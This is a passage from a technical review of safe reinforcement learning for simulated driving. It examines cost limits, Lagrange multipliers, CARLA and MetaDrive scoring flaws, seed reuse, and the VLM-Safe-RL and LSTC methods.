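Novelty measures do not use cells. In random network distillation, one network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a few numbers, and a second network learns to predict them. The prediction error is large for unfamiliar observations and shrinks as they become familiar. Tetteh and Fleming used this error as a warning of danger in a simulated car race. At both difficulty levels with obstacles, the learner made almost no progress and exceeded its cost limit in all three runs. They think the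 second network memorised the car's repetitive states, after which the error carried no information. Although they did not test the error as a measure of exploration, their result suggests that it can fade before the learner has learned to drive.

It helps to read safety, coverage and progress together. The table adds two more cars to the example.

| Car | Feasible state rate | Cells visited | Route completed |
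|---|---|---|---|
| Parked | 100% | 1 of 100 | 0% |
| Repeats the first 200 metres | 99.8% | 20 of 100 | 20% |
| Drives the whole route with care | 99% | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Drives the whole route, often too close to others | 80% | 100 of 100 | 100% |

The parked car scores best if only safety is measured, and the last two cars score the same on coverage and progress. Coverage is most informative when it counts only the cells that are new in each round, because a fully trained policy may cover the whole route on every drive without trying anything whose result it can't predict.

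Some learners in real experiments resemble the parked car. In tests on Tetteh and Fleming's hardest race track, a learner with a cost limit had catastrophes in 2% of its drives, compared with 8% for their own method, but it hardly moved. In the overtaking task of Li, Kooij and Spaan, the learner with 97 collisions ran out of time in 887 of its 2,000 test drives and collided in 8.7% of the rest. The learner with 99 collisions never ran out of time and collided in 5.0% of its drives.

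### Cost per drive and cost per kilometre

Because a longer route offers more chances for harm, comparing costs across routes means dividing them by the kilometres driven.

The method of Xuemin Hu and colleagues had an average cost of 1.31 per drive, or roughly 4 per kilometre if their routes are about 330 metres long, as their reward suggests. At that rate, the cost would be about 6 on a 1.5-kilometre route and 50 on a 12.4-kilometre one. A policy with a cost of 5 on the 12.4-kilometre route would have almost four times their method's cost per drive, but only a tenth of its cost per kilometre (0.4). The conversion is approximate because drives that end early cover less than the full route, which would make the true cost per kilometre somewhat higher. The cost includes lane departures as well as collisions.

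Crash rates per drive can mislead when methods cover different distances, even on the same routes. Qu and colleagues list earlier results from a MetaDrive benchmark with recorded traffic, where the first contact with another vehicle ends the drive. A standard reinforcement learner, TD3, crashed in 18.9% of its drives, and a version of it with a cost limit crashed in 22.8%. The standard learner covered more than ten times the distance on average, so the version with the cost limit crashed about 13 times as often over the same distance. The benchmark may explain part of this, because recorded traffic does not react, and a vehicle that slows down or stops can be hit from behind.

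The number of infractions per 100 km is undefined for a parked car, and it is misleadingly low for a vehicle that stops before every difficult junction, because that vehicle drives only the easy kilometres. This is a reason to report how often a vehicle gets stuck, as Qu and colleagues do. A later version of their system hit fewer pedestrians per 100 km than the previous version, but it got stuck in 11.0% of its drives, up from 6.6%.

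### Does CARLA's driving score reward stopping early?

CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* defines the driving score as route completion multiplied by a penalty. *SimLingo* (2025) describes how this penalty shrinks by a fixed factor with every infraction. Zimmerlin and colleagues demonstrated with their own system that the score rewards stopping early on long routes. Qu and colleagues use a similar score, with factors of 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting another vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a fixed object, 0.70 for running a red light and 0.80 for ignoring a stop sign.

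With these factors, stopping early raises a vehicle's score if the full route would involve at least two expected collisions with other vehicles, evenly spaced. With ten expected collisions, completing the route scores 0.6 points, while stopping after a fifth of it scores 7.2.

The CARLA organisers agreed that this went against the benchmark's aim, and they changed the penalty. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, it is 1 / (1 + the severity-weighted count of infractions). The next table compares the two versions for a completed route, assuming a weight of 2/3 in the new formula so that the first collision lowers the score by the same amount in both.

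| Collisions on the route | Score, old penalty | Score, new penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 36 | 43 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 23 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 13 |

With ten evenly spaced collisions, stopping after a fifth of the route now scores 8.6 and completing it scores 13, so stopping early no longer raises the score.

But some parts of a real route are more dangerous than others. Suppose a vehicle has completed 90% of a route without an infraction, and the last part contains a junction where it is certain to collide. It scores 90 if it stops before the junction and 60 if it goes on. A learner trained on this score could still learn to stop before difficult places, which are often where it most needs to explore.

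The new score still depends on route length. A vehicle with one collision every 5 kilometres and the same weight scores about 88 on a 1-kilometre route and 38 on a 12.4-kilometre one. Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed a normalised score as another remedy. *PlanT 2.0* uses it for the 12.4-kilometre routes and the official score for shorter ones, so scores within one paper can follow different formulas.

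Readers also can't calculate the overall driving score from the average completion and average penalty, because CARLA scores each route and then averages those scores. Suppose a vehicle stops after 20% of one route without an infraction and completes another with a penalty of 0.2. Both routes score 20, so the overall score is 20. Multiplying the average completion (60%) by the average penalty (0.6) would give 36.

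### Test roads that were not new

A single simulator setting can also cause a test meant for unfamiliar roads to reuse training roads. MetaDrive generates each scenario, meaning a road with its traffic, from a number called a seed. According to Tetteh and Fleming, the simulator divides the seed by the number of scenarios, which is 100 by default, and uses the remainder to pick one. They had reserved seeds 10,000 to 10,019 for testing, but these leave remainders of 0 to 19, which correspond to scenarios in the training set.

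They were comparing a standard learner, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, with their own version, which also receives danger estimates from a network that matches camera images with written descriptions. With the default setting, both had catastrophes in about 40% of test drives. Tetteh and Fleming then raised the number of scenarios to 10,000 and obtained these rates:

| MetaDrive roads | Standard learner | With danger estimates |
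|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% |

Only the difference on the Medium roads was statistically significant.

The correction is harder to understand. By the rule they describe, seed 10,000 still leads to scenario 0 when there are 10,000 scenarios, so the test would still use scenarios 0 to 19. The change may have helped anyway, because they used 10,000 scenarios for all their MetaDrive runs, and any one of 10,000 scenarios should come up much less often in training than one of 100.

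After the correction, the standard learner's catastrophe rate on the Medium roads was close to the earlier 40%, and the other learner's rate was much lower. This is surprising because testing on familiar roads should make a learner look safer than it is, so the correction should have raised the rates. The case is a good reason to publish training and testing scenarios, but it leaves some doubt about how much the danger estimates helped.

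### Why a few seeds are not enough

Seeds also set other random choices, such as a network's starting weights and the actions it samples. Repeating an experiment with several seeds shows how much of a result is due to chance. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) warned that CARLA results can vary a lot between training runs and between tests, and averaged its results over three training runs, each tested three times. Other studies repeat different parts of the experiment.

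| Study | Training runs per method | Test drives per method |
|---|---|---|
| Xuemin Hu and colleagues | not stated | 10 groups of 20 |
| Li, Kooij and Spaan, driving tasks | 1 | 2,000 per task |
| Tetteh and Fleming, Medium roads | 5 | 100 |
| Qu and colleagues, CARLA | 1 | 228 (76 routes, 3 traffic seeds) |

Measuring a low collision risk takes many test drives. If a vehicle completes n drives without a collision, its risk per drive could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, or 3% after 100 drives. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.5% risk requires about 4,700 drives with each policy. With only 100 drives each, each policy would most likely have one collision or none.

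More test drives don't make up for too few training runs. The 2,000 drives of Li, Kooij and Spaan measure one trained policy fairly precisely, but another run of the same algorithm could produce a safer or more dangerous policy. Tetteh and Fleming saw large differences between runs on the Hard roads. Their method had catastrophes in 31% of drives on average over five runs, but in 55% of drives in one run. In that run the Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost, ended at 0.10, while in another it reached 0.93.

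Three runs per method provide only weak evidence, even if all three runs of a new method are safer than all three runs of the old one. There are 20 ways to divide six runs into two groups of three, so if the methods were equally good, this result would occur by chance one time in 20. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a test that compares the runs in this way can therefore never give a p-value below 0.05. With five runs of one method and three of the other, the lowest possible p-value is 1 in 56, or about 0.018.

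The paper estimates that its method lowered the catastrophe rate on the Medium roads by 5 to 26 percentage points. A simple calculation that treats all 200 drives as independent gives a wider range, about 2 to 28 points. Even that range may be too narrow, because each trained policy contributed 20 drives, and the outcomes of those 20 all depend on what that policy learned.

Researchers can remove some of the noise by testing every method under the same conditions. Qu and colleagues start all their systems in the same traffic on the same 76 routes and compare the scores route by route, so that a difficult route counts against every system equally. This compares the trained systems more precisely, but it can't show how a second training run would turn out.

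## Does a limit on the total cost of a drive keep exploration safe?

A limit on total cost can make a learner safer as training goes on, but it does not prevent the early collisions. The usual method penalizes cost and increases the weight of that penalty while the average drive is over the limit, so the weight rises only after the harm has happened. In 2026 two researchers tried to raise it sooner with a model that scores images for danger, but they reported in a follow-up paper that the danger score had almost no effect on the weight.

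### How the limit enters training

Xuemin Hu and colleagues call the limit on expected total cost the long-term constraint. To apply it, they train a cost value network (a cost critic) to predict discounted future cost. After each step, the algorithm compares the network's prediction with the cost of that step plus the discount factor γ times the prediction for the next state, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The network can predict a collision before contact, but only after training on data that includes collisions.

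The next step combines reward and cost into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(C(\pi)-d\big)$$

Here J is the expected total reward of the policy π, C is its expected total cost, d is the limit and λ is the Lagrange multiplier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint. If the penalty is too low, reckless driving still gains more reward than it loses. If it is too high, the best policy may be to stand still. Nobody knows the right penalty in advance, so the algorithm searches for it by alternating between two updates.

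The policy update makes an action more likely if A − λA_c is positive. A is how much more reward the action brought than the value network predicted, and A_c is the same difference for cost. The multiplier update then compares the measured cost with the limit, using a step size α:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\alpha\,(C_{\text{measured}}-d)\big)$$

Some implementations update the multiplier before the policy, so that the new price already applies to the latest batch of drives.

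### One update with numbers

The following illustrative example uses the starting multiplier of 0.1 and the step size of 0.025 from the settings of Xuemin Hu and colleagues. The cost of 15 per drive is close to the cost their PPO learner incurred in tests without a limit, and the limit of 1 comes from the MetaDrive benchmark.

$$\lambda = 0.1+0.025\times(15-1)=0.45$$

Suppose that, after the algorithm rescales reward and cost to a similar range, overtaking brought 1 unit more reward and 3 units more cost than predicted. With the old multiplier, its score is 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.7, so the policy update makes overtaking more likely. With the new one, the score is 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −0.35, so the update makes overtaking less likely.

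Without the rescaling, a multiplier of 0.45 would make a collision count for less than losing half a metre of progress, because each metre earns one point of reward.

Before this first correction, the learner must collect a batch of 20,000 steps. If it averages 36 km/h with steps of a tenth of a second, a 330-metre drive takes 330 steps, and the batch contains about 60 drives with a total cost of about 900. If every drive lasts 1,000 steps, the batch contains only 20 drives, with a total cost of 300. The number of separate collisions is lower than the total cost, because some of the cost comes from lane departures and one long contact may count at several steps.

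The harm also continues after the first correction. If the average cost fell steadily from 15 to 1 over the next 50 batches of 60 drives, those batches would add about 24,000 to the total.

The multiplier can also rise much faster than it falls. Cost is never below zero, so with a limit of 1 the multiplier can drop by at most 0.025 per update. Undoing the rise from 0.1 to 0.45 would take 14 batches without any harm. Until then, the penalty may be too high, which encourages the learner to brake too much or stop.

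Some implementations make the first correction even smaller by using Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the size of recent gradients. The first step is therefore the same size however far the cost is over the limit. In *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, two learners exceeded their limit by 45 and 150 in the first round of training, yet both multipliers rose from 0.001 to 0.036. In the worked example, Adam would raise the multiplier only to 0.125, and the policy update would still make overtaking more likely.

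### What CPO and PID multipliers were meant to fix

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, was meant to keep every new policy within the limit without waiting for a penalty weight on cost to settle. *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026) describes how CPO works in an application outside driving. CPO treats reward and cost as linear near the current policy, looks within a small distance for the best policy that meets the limit, and checks the resulting step. If no policy within that distance meets the limit, the update only tries to reduce cost.

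A learner with a cost of 15 and a limit of 1 would therefore ignore reward until its cost was low enough. It would still have to drive with its first, dangerous policy to measure that cost. The linear approximation can also be wrong. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits CPO with nearly satisfying the constraint at each update, while the main strength of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier is that it is easy to add to existing code.

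In 2020 Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a PID multiplier to reduce oscillation. PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of a common type of controller. The ordinary multiplier has only the integral term, which adds up past violations. In the worked example, if the cost falls from 15 to 5 in the next batch, the multiplier still rises from 0.45 to 0.55. It keeps rising until the cost reaches the limit, so it is highest just when the learner no longer needs a larger penalty. The policy can then become too cautious, after which the multiplier slowly falls and the collisions return.

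The proportional term depends on the current violation, and the derivative term depends on how fast the violation is changing. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* uses a weight of 0.1 for the proportional term and 0.01 for the integral term. With these weights, a starting value of zero and no derivative term, the multiplier would be 1.54 after the batch with a cost of 15 and 0.58 after the batch with a cost of 5. The multiplier falls as the driving improves, but it still rises above zero only after the first batch.

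Researchers were still working on the oscillation in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a controller that also estimates outside disturbances, and shows that the ordinary and PID multipliers have the form of special cases of this controller. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) found that when a vehicle learner broke its constraint, a fast-growing multiplier could make the policy updates so large that training became unstable. Starting with a higher multiplier, between 4 and 6, didn't solve this. In two types of training scenario, it made the vehicle follow its path less well without making it clearly safer. The comparison used only one random seed, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

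### The limit applies to the average drive

Even when the multiplier settles, individual drives can far exceed the limit. In a simulated car race, *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* allowed an average cost of 25 per drive, with a cost of 1 for each step in contact with a barrier. In tests after training, PPO with a PID multiplier averaged 23.2, just within the limit, but 15% of its drives exceeded 25 and 9% exceeded 100.

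One multiplier also gives a collision the same weight everywhere on the route. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a network to give every state its own multiplier, so a collision can have more weight at a dangerous junction than on an empty straight. Standard training of such a network causes severe oscillation, so the paper adds a penalty that grows with the square of the violation to compensate for the delay before the multipliers adjust.

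Xuemin Hu and colleagues also object that a limit on expected cost guarantees safety only after convergence. Their results suggest that the method does eventually reduce harm, since PPO's average cost in tests was 15.25 without a multiplier and 2.56 with one. But both figures are for trained policies, so they leave out the collisions during training.

Li, Kooij and Spaan say the limit should apply during data collection as well as in tests. They think on-policy methods such as PPO meet this requirement naturally, because the constrained policy is also the one that drives. This seems right once that policy is within the limit, but it offers no protection in the batches before then. Off-policy methods, which reuse old data, often explore with a second policy that takes more chances, so the trained policy can respect the limit while the exploring one breaks it.

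### Could a danger signal raise the price sooner?

In June 2026 Tetteh and Fleming argued that any method that responds only after cost has built up is too late at racing speed. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, detects danger with CLIP, a vision-language model that scores how well an image matches a written description. CLIP's weights don't change during training. It compares images of the car with four descriptions of danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and the average match gives a danger score between 0 and 1.

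The multiplier update has one new term:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta_1(J_C-d)+\eta_2(\bar c_{\text{vlm}}-\tau)\big)$$

J_C is the average cost per drive, and the limit d is 25. The new term uses the average danger score c̄ and a threshold τ of 0.5. The step sizes η₁ and η₂ are 0.035 and 0.01. If the danger score rose as the car approached a barrier, the multiplier could start to grow before the car had hit many barriers.

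A second set of descriptions, such as driving safely in the centre of the track, gives a bonus that the algorithm adds to the reward. In the gated version, this bonus shrinks when an image doesn't clearly match either set. The June paper reported these results at the end of training on the hardest racing level, which has 200 barriers:

| Method | Return | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 1.3 | 269.2 |
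| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.7 | 55.8 |
| CPO | 0.3 | 36.1 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 0.2 | 22.8 |
| VLM-Safe-RL without the gate | 63.8 | 40.2 |
| VLM-Safe-RL with the gate | 31.8 | 22.5 |

CPO and PPO with an ordinary multiplier both had almost no return and still exceeded the limit. Only the gated method stayed within the limit while keeping a substantial return, which Tetteh and Fleming took as evidence that early warnings work.

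### The return came from the bonus

*Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL*, published by the same two researchers in September 2026, overturns that conclusion. The returns in the table include the bonus, which the learner receives at every step whether or not the car moves forward. A typical match score of about 0.635, with a weight of 0.1, adds up to 63.5 points over 1,000 steps, which is nearly all of the 63.8 points of the version without the gate. When the researchers tested the gated method without the bonus, its return was 0.06.

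In the detailed tests, which covered 1,000 drives with six methods, no car completed even the first of the track's seven stages. The gated learner had much in common with the cautious learners it was meant to outperform.

The high costs of the two baselines also depended on how the researchers ran them. In the June paper, Tetteh and Fleming had already repeated the PPO-with-multiplier and CPO runs in a version of the simulator without the image model. The costs were then 20.9 and 23.0, both within the limit, but the cars again hardly moved forward. Each repeat used only two training runs, but the results show that these methods could meet the limit on this track by making almost no progress.

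The gated method's low cost may not be due only to a lack of movement. In the September tests, its cost per unit of distance was about 7, compared with 17 for CPO and 60 for PPO without a limit. However, the methods also differed in settings such as the number of policy updates. A multiplier-based PPO learner with more closely matched settings had an average test cost of 10.7, about half the gated method's 22.1. The researchers did not measure how far that learner drove, so it is unclear which was safer per unit of distance.

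### Why the danger score had so little effect

The danger term hardly affected the multipliers. The average score was 0.624, so the term came to 0.01 × 0.124, or about 0.001. With a cost of 40, the ordinary term in the June formula is 0.035 × 15, or about 0.5, which is more than 400 times as large. *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* recalculated the multipliers of 189 training runs without the danger term, and none changed by more than 0.0004.

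Giving the term more weight would not make it an early warning, even with a perfect danger detector. The multiplier changes only once per round of 20,000 steps, after the drives and their collisions are over, so a run of a million steps has 50 corrections. Averaging the scores over a round also removes their order, so a high score a second before a collision counts the same as one a second after it. If the detector's average score rose and fell with the cost, a larger weight would have the same effect as a stricter cost limit.

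The scores did not predict collisions. The June paper showed a danger score that rose before contact, but only for one drive. In September the researchers checked 360 drives and found that scores were on average lower when a contact followed within 1 to 40 steps (up to 1.6 seconds) than when none did. This test covered only the racing simulator, so the scores might still have some predictive value in ordinary traffic.

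### Why did it fail on the hard roads?

In the June MetaDrive tests, Tetteh and Fleming found a clear gain from VLM-Safe-RL only on the Medium roads.

They gave two reasons for the failure on the Hard roads: roundabouts and intersections hide other vehicles until it is too late to brake or steer away, and chance events early in training determined the multiplier's final value. The average danger score was between 0.602 and 0.604 in all five runs, so it could not explain why the final multipliers differed so much. The run with the lowest multiplier and the most catastrophes also had the lowest early costs, so its multiplier had barely grown.

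To test the second explanation, that the multiplier stayed too low, they repeated the five runs with a starting multiplier of 0.5 instead of 0.001. The overall catastrophe rate fell from 31% to 25%, which could easily be chance. The worst run again had catastrophes in 55% of its drives, even though its multiplier now ended at 1.57, the highest of the five. In another run, the multiplier ended at 1.29 instead of 0.47, yet the catastrophe rate rose from zero to 30%. So a low multiplier can't be the whole explanation.

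The September paper suggests a simpler one. The danger score hardly changed the multiplier in any of the runs, so it could not have made the Hard roads safer even with a clear view. The pattern that the June paper tried to explain also disappeared when the researchers measured catastrophe rates again, with more drives per run and fixed traffic:

| Roads | June, standard learner | June, VLM-Safe-RL | September, standard learner | September, VLM-Safe-RL |
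|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 30% | 35% | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 41% | 26% | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 33% | 31% | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The gain on the Medium roads disappeared, and one appeared on the Hard roads. The new gain was statistically significant over ten training runs per method, but *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* gives reasons to doubt its size. Two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 11.5 percentage points on the four seeds they shared, almost as much as the gain of 12.2 points. Some of the gain may also come from learners that did less. With VLM-Safe-RL, 28.6% of drives on the Hard roads had no cost and very little return, compared with 5.2% for the standard learner. Because of the MetaDrive sampling fault, both sets of tests used scenarios from the training pool, so neither shows how the learners would drive on new roads.

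## Does adding a check on the next few moments help?

A check on the next few moments can penalise near misses, while a limit on total cost counts only actual harm. In one set of simulator experiments, a learner trained with both constraints reached its destination more often and had a lower average cost than learners with only a cost limit. But the experiments don't isolate the effect of the check, and they provide little evidence of better exploration on long drives.

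Xuemin Hu and colleagues posted the method, called long and short-term constraints (LSTC), as a preprint in March 2024 and revised it that September. rankdblp's *Bo Tang* page lists a 2026 article by the same five researchers in *IEEE Transactions on Systems, Man, and Cybernetics: Systems*. The figures below are from the revised preprint.

### How the check works

LSTC keeps the limit on expected total cost and adds a short-term constraint requiring the current state and the next five to be feasible. Hu and colleagues take their rules for feasible states from earlier work on safe reinforcement learning.

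The learner in the earlier example is four seconds from hitting a slow car. Under a three-second rule, its state becomes infeasible after ten 0.1-second steps. The check fails at step 5 because the state five steps later is infeasible. At that point, the collision is 3.5 seconds away and the cost is still zero.

A neural network, which Hu and colleagues call the validation network, performs the check. It takes a short sequence of states and returns a number B, which should be zero or less if every state is feasible and above zero otherwise. Its training minimises the sum of two losses:

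$$L_B=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\max(B,0)]}_{\text{all states feasible}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,[\max(-B,0)]}_{\text{at least one infeasible}}$$

A feasible sequence adds 0.3 to the loss when B = 0.3 and nothing when B = −0.3. These amounts are reversed for a sequence that contains an infeasible state.

These losses only push B toward the correct sign and don't determine its size, so an infeasible sequence could get a value of 0.01 or 5 with the same loss. A network that returned zero for every input would have a perfect loss while detecting no danger. Training may never produce such a network, but a small margin in the formula would have ruled it out.

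The network also doesn't forecast anything. During training it receives states that the simulator has already recorded and the rules have already classified. To run the check while driving, the vehicle would need a model that predicts its next five states, and the paper doesn't describe one. LSTC therefore changes the policy only after the batch of drives is complete, and doesn't block any actions during them.

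### Two multipliers in one update

The policy has to maximise expected reward J while expected cost C stays under the limit d and B stays at or below zero. Each constraint has its own Lagrange multiplier, λₗ for the long-term one and λₛ for the short-term one:

$$L=J-\lambda_l\,(C-d)-\lambda_s B$$

The PPO update gives every recorded action a score S. As before, A is the difference between actual and predicted reward, and A_c is the difference between actual and predicted cost.

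$$S=A-\lambda_l A_c-\lambda_s B$$

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\,\big[\min\big(\rho S,\ \text{clip}(\rho,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,S\big)\big]$$

The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. Clipping removes any further gain from moving the ratio more than ε from 1. With the common choice of ε = 0.2, making a good action more than 20% more likely brings no further gain.

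Suppose the learner overtakes through a narrow gap without touching anything. The move brings 0.4 more reward than predicted and no extra cost, but one of the next five states is infeasible and B is 1. With only a cost limit, the score is 0.4 and the move becomes more likely. LSTC starts with a short-term multiplier of 0.5, so its score is 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1 and the move becomes less likely. The learner can learn from a near miss in its first update, before the multiplier grows. This result depends on the size of B, which is undetermined. If the network had returned 0.1 for the same sequence, the score would be 0.35 and the dangerous move would become more likely.

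The short-term constraint is also less strict in training than in its definition. It is supposed to hold for every sequence, but all sequences share one multiplier, and the update uses batch averages. If 5% of sequences have a B of 1 and the rest have −0.1, the average is −0.045. The constraint then holds on average, although one sequence in 20 contains an infeasible state.

The paper's formula lets the multipliers rise and fall, but its pseudocode changes them only when there is a violation, so they would never come down after rising. The paper doesn't specify which version the experiments used. This matters because the pseudocode would make the learner permanently more cautious after early violations.

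Once a collision is unavoidable, B is similar for every action. It is more useful in slightly earlier states, where braking still leads to a feasible sequence but accelerating does not.

### How LSTC compared with other methods

Hu and colleagues trained their learner for 10 million steps on 20 random MetaDrive maps and tested it on 20 others. The roads had three lanes, with 12 vehicles per kilometre in each lane averaging 30 km/h. Each road block had an 80% chance of an accident, so a route of three blocks would almost always include at least one. They don't list the map seeds, so readers can't rule out the kind of overlap between training and test roads that Tetteh and Fleming found in their own MetaDrive tests.

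| Method | Success rate | Episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 71% ± 19% | 15.25 ± 6.11 |
| PPO-Lag | 63% ± 12% | 2.56 ± 0.89 |
| TRPO-Lag | 27% ± 19% | 1.57 ± 1.06 |
| TD3-Lag | 74% ± 5% | 9.23 ± 4.88 |
| Recovery RL | 78% ± 6% | 14.18 ± 1.92 |
| Safety layer | 73% ± 4% | 12.91 ± 1.10 |
| FAC | 68% ± 4% | 3.29 ± 0.50 |
| EPO | 73% ± 5% | 4.29 ± 0.71 |
| LSTC | 91% ± 11% | 1.31 ± 1.02 |

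"Lag" marks a standard algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier on total cost. The ± figures are standard deviations across ten groups of 20 test drives.

LSTC had the best result on both measures. Its lead of 13 percentage points in arrivals over Recovery RL is more than three times the standard error, so luck in the test drives is an unlikely explanation. Its lead in cost over TRPO-Lag is much less certain, because the difference is 0.26 with a standard error of about 0.47. But TRPO-Lag is a weak competitor, since it arrived in only about a quarter of its drives. These calculations leave out luck in training, because the paper doesn't state how many times the researchers trained each method.

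The five methods from TD3-Lag to EPO in the table come from SafeRL-Kit, a toolkit for comparing safe learners in driving. If each drive is independent and has a 73% chance of success, the success rates of groups of 20 drives should have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, but the standard deviations for these five methods are only 4 to 6 points. The researchers may have tested them differently or averaged over more drives. The averages could still be right, but the table's nine rows may not all come from the same test.

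An average cost of 1.31 is also far from the paper's goal of a policy that never enters an infeasible state. Such a policy would have hardly any collisions.

### Limits on every state

The feasible actor-critic (FAC) and exact penalty optimisation (EPO) also try to make individual states safe, but they use predicted cost. FAC limits the expected future cost from each state and gives each state its own multiplier. Hu and colleagues explain that EPO keeps this limit but replaces all the multipliers with one fixed weight.

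Suppose the expected future cost is 0.2 on most of a route and 3 at the entrance to a roundabout. The average may well be below 1, which would satisfy an ordinary cost limit of 1. But the entrance violates a limit of 1 applied to every state, so the learner has to change how it enters the roundabout.

FAC and EPO can identify danger only after their cost networks have learned from collisions and lane departures. LSTC's rules identify infeasible states from the first batch, but someone has to write those rules. The cost networks can cover a longer period, because they also count predicted collisions well beyond the next five steps.

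In these tests, a limit on every state did not make driving safer than a limit on the average. FAC and EPO both had higher costs than PPO-Lag, although they also arrived more often.

Hu and colleagues then ran PPO, PPO-Lag, EPO and LSTC 50 times each in four difficult scenarios. Each cell gives the success rate and the episode cost.

| Method | Ramp entry | Sharp left turn | Roundabout | Intersection |
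|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 98%, 3.10 | 100%, 3.70 | 80%, 4.70 | 86%, 1.32 |
| PPO-Lag | 98%, 0.04 | 78%, 1.82 | 78%, 1.82 | 92%, 1.82 |
| EPO | 94%, 0.88 | 52%, 0.58 | 72%, 0.60 | 86%, 0.46 |
| LSTC | 100%, 0.02 | 100%, 0.12 | 94%, 0.88 | 100%, 0.64 |

LSTC arrived most often in every scenario, tying with PPO on the sharp left turn. EPO had a lower cost than LSTC in the roundabout and at the intersection. Hu and colleagues attribute this to other simulated vehicles running into LSTC's vehicle while it cautiously waits to yield. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't report which vehicle hit the other. If the rules measure time to collision only for the vehicle in front, a car waiting at a roundabout would be in a feasible state even if another car were about to hit it from behind.

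EPO's vehicle, by contrast, often left the lane to avoid other cars, and Hu and colleagues attribute its low success rate to this. On the sharp left turn, it reached its destination in barely half of its drives.

The figures for PPO-Lag may be unreliable. Its cost is listed as exactly 1.82 in three scenarios, which would require a total of 91 over 50 drives in each. A copying error seems more likely than coincidence.

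### Did LSTC explore better over long distances?

LSTC's feasible state rate rose quickly during training and stayed high. This only weakly supports the claim that LSTC improves long-distance exploration, because the rate doesn't measure how varied the visited states were. The short-term constraint also trains the policy to raise this rate, so LSTC would be expected to lead on it.

The other training curves are better evidence. LSTC's episode reward levelled off after 1.5 million steps, earlier than that of PPO, PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag, while its cost fell and its success rate rose. A car that avoided cost by staying still could not have raised its success rate. PPO's cost stayed above 10 throughout training. The learner with the short-term constraint therefore seems to have learned sooner, and with less harm, how to complete its drives, although the paper does not report the total harm during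 training.

It is less clear that the advantage has anything to do with distance, since the routes were probably only a little over 300 metres long. However, the paper reports success rates for both single scenarios and whole maps, which allows a rough comparison. If a whole map were like several scenarios in a row, each with the same chance of success, one could calculate the number of scenarios from the drop between the two rates.

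| Method | Success in single scenarios (average of four) | Success on whole maps | Scenarios in a row that would explain the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91% | 71% | 3.6 |
| PPO-Lag | 86.5% | 63% | 3.2 |
| EPO | 76% | 73% | 1.1 |
| LSTC | 98.5% | 91% | 6.2 |

LSTC has the highest number in the last column. A learner with a special ability for long drives should have a low one, because it should lose less than the others as the drive gets longer. The number is very uncertain, because LSTC failed only three times in 200 scenario drives, and the true value could be as low as about two. The maps also contain kinds of road that the four scenarios don't. Still, nothing here suggests that LSTC handles longer drives better than other methods do. Its better driving on each section is enough to explain its lead.

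Better driving on each section would matter a great deal on a long route. If the test routes are about 330 metres long and the risk per metre stays the same, LSTC would complete about 65% of 1.5-kilometre routes and PPO about 21%. LSTC would complete about 3% of 12.4-kilometre routes. Nobody has tested these projections.

LSTC's trained vehicle also seems cautious. In plots of the scenario tests, it kept a steady speed, stayed mostly in the middle lane and rarely changed lanes. This may be good driving, but it may also mean that the short-term penalty taught the vehicle to avoid lane changes in general. The plots only cover driving after training, so they don't show how many lane changes it tried during training.

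### What was the gain due to?

Hu and colleagues did not run an ablation, in which they would have removed the short-term or long-term constraint from LSTC to measure its effect.

PPO-Lag is the closest comparison to LSTC, since both use PPO with a limit on total cost. LSTC had a success rate of 91%, compared with 63% for PPO-Lag, and roughly half the cost. But the paper doesn't give the cost limit or PPO-Lag's other settings, and a stricter limit or a different starting multiplier could account for some of the difference.

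Even if the short-term constraint caused the whole gain, the rules might be responsible rather than the five-step check. The rules give LSTC information about near misses that its competitors' cost signal lacks. Researchers could give PPO-Lag the same information by adding a cost of 1 for every infeasible state. PPO-Lag would then learn about the next few steps without a separate check, because with the MetaDrive benchmark's settings, an unexpected cost five steps later still has about 74% of its weight when PPO evaluates the current action. If this simpler learner did as well as LSTC, the validation network and the second multiplier would be unnecessary.

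### Is half a second enough?

The check covers five steps, which is very little time for a car. Hu and colleagues don't state how long a step lasts. If it lasts a tenth of a second, the check covers half a second, or 11 metres at their top speed of 80 km/h. Even if a step were twice as long, the check would cover 22 metres, still less than the stopping distance of about 35 metres.

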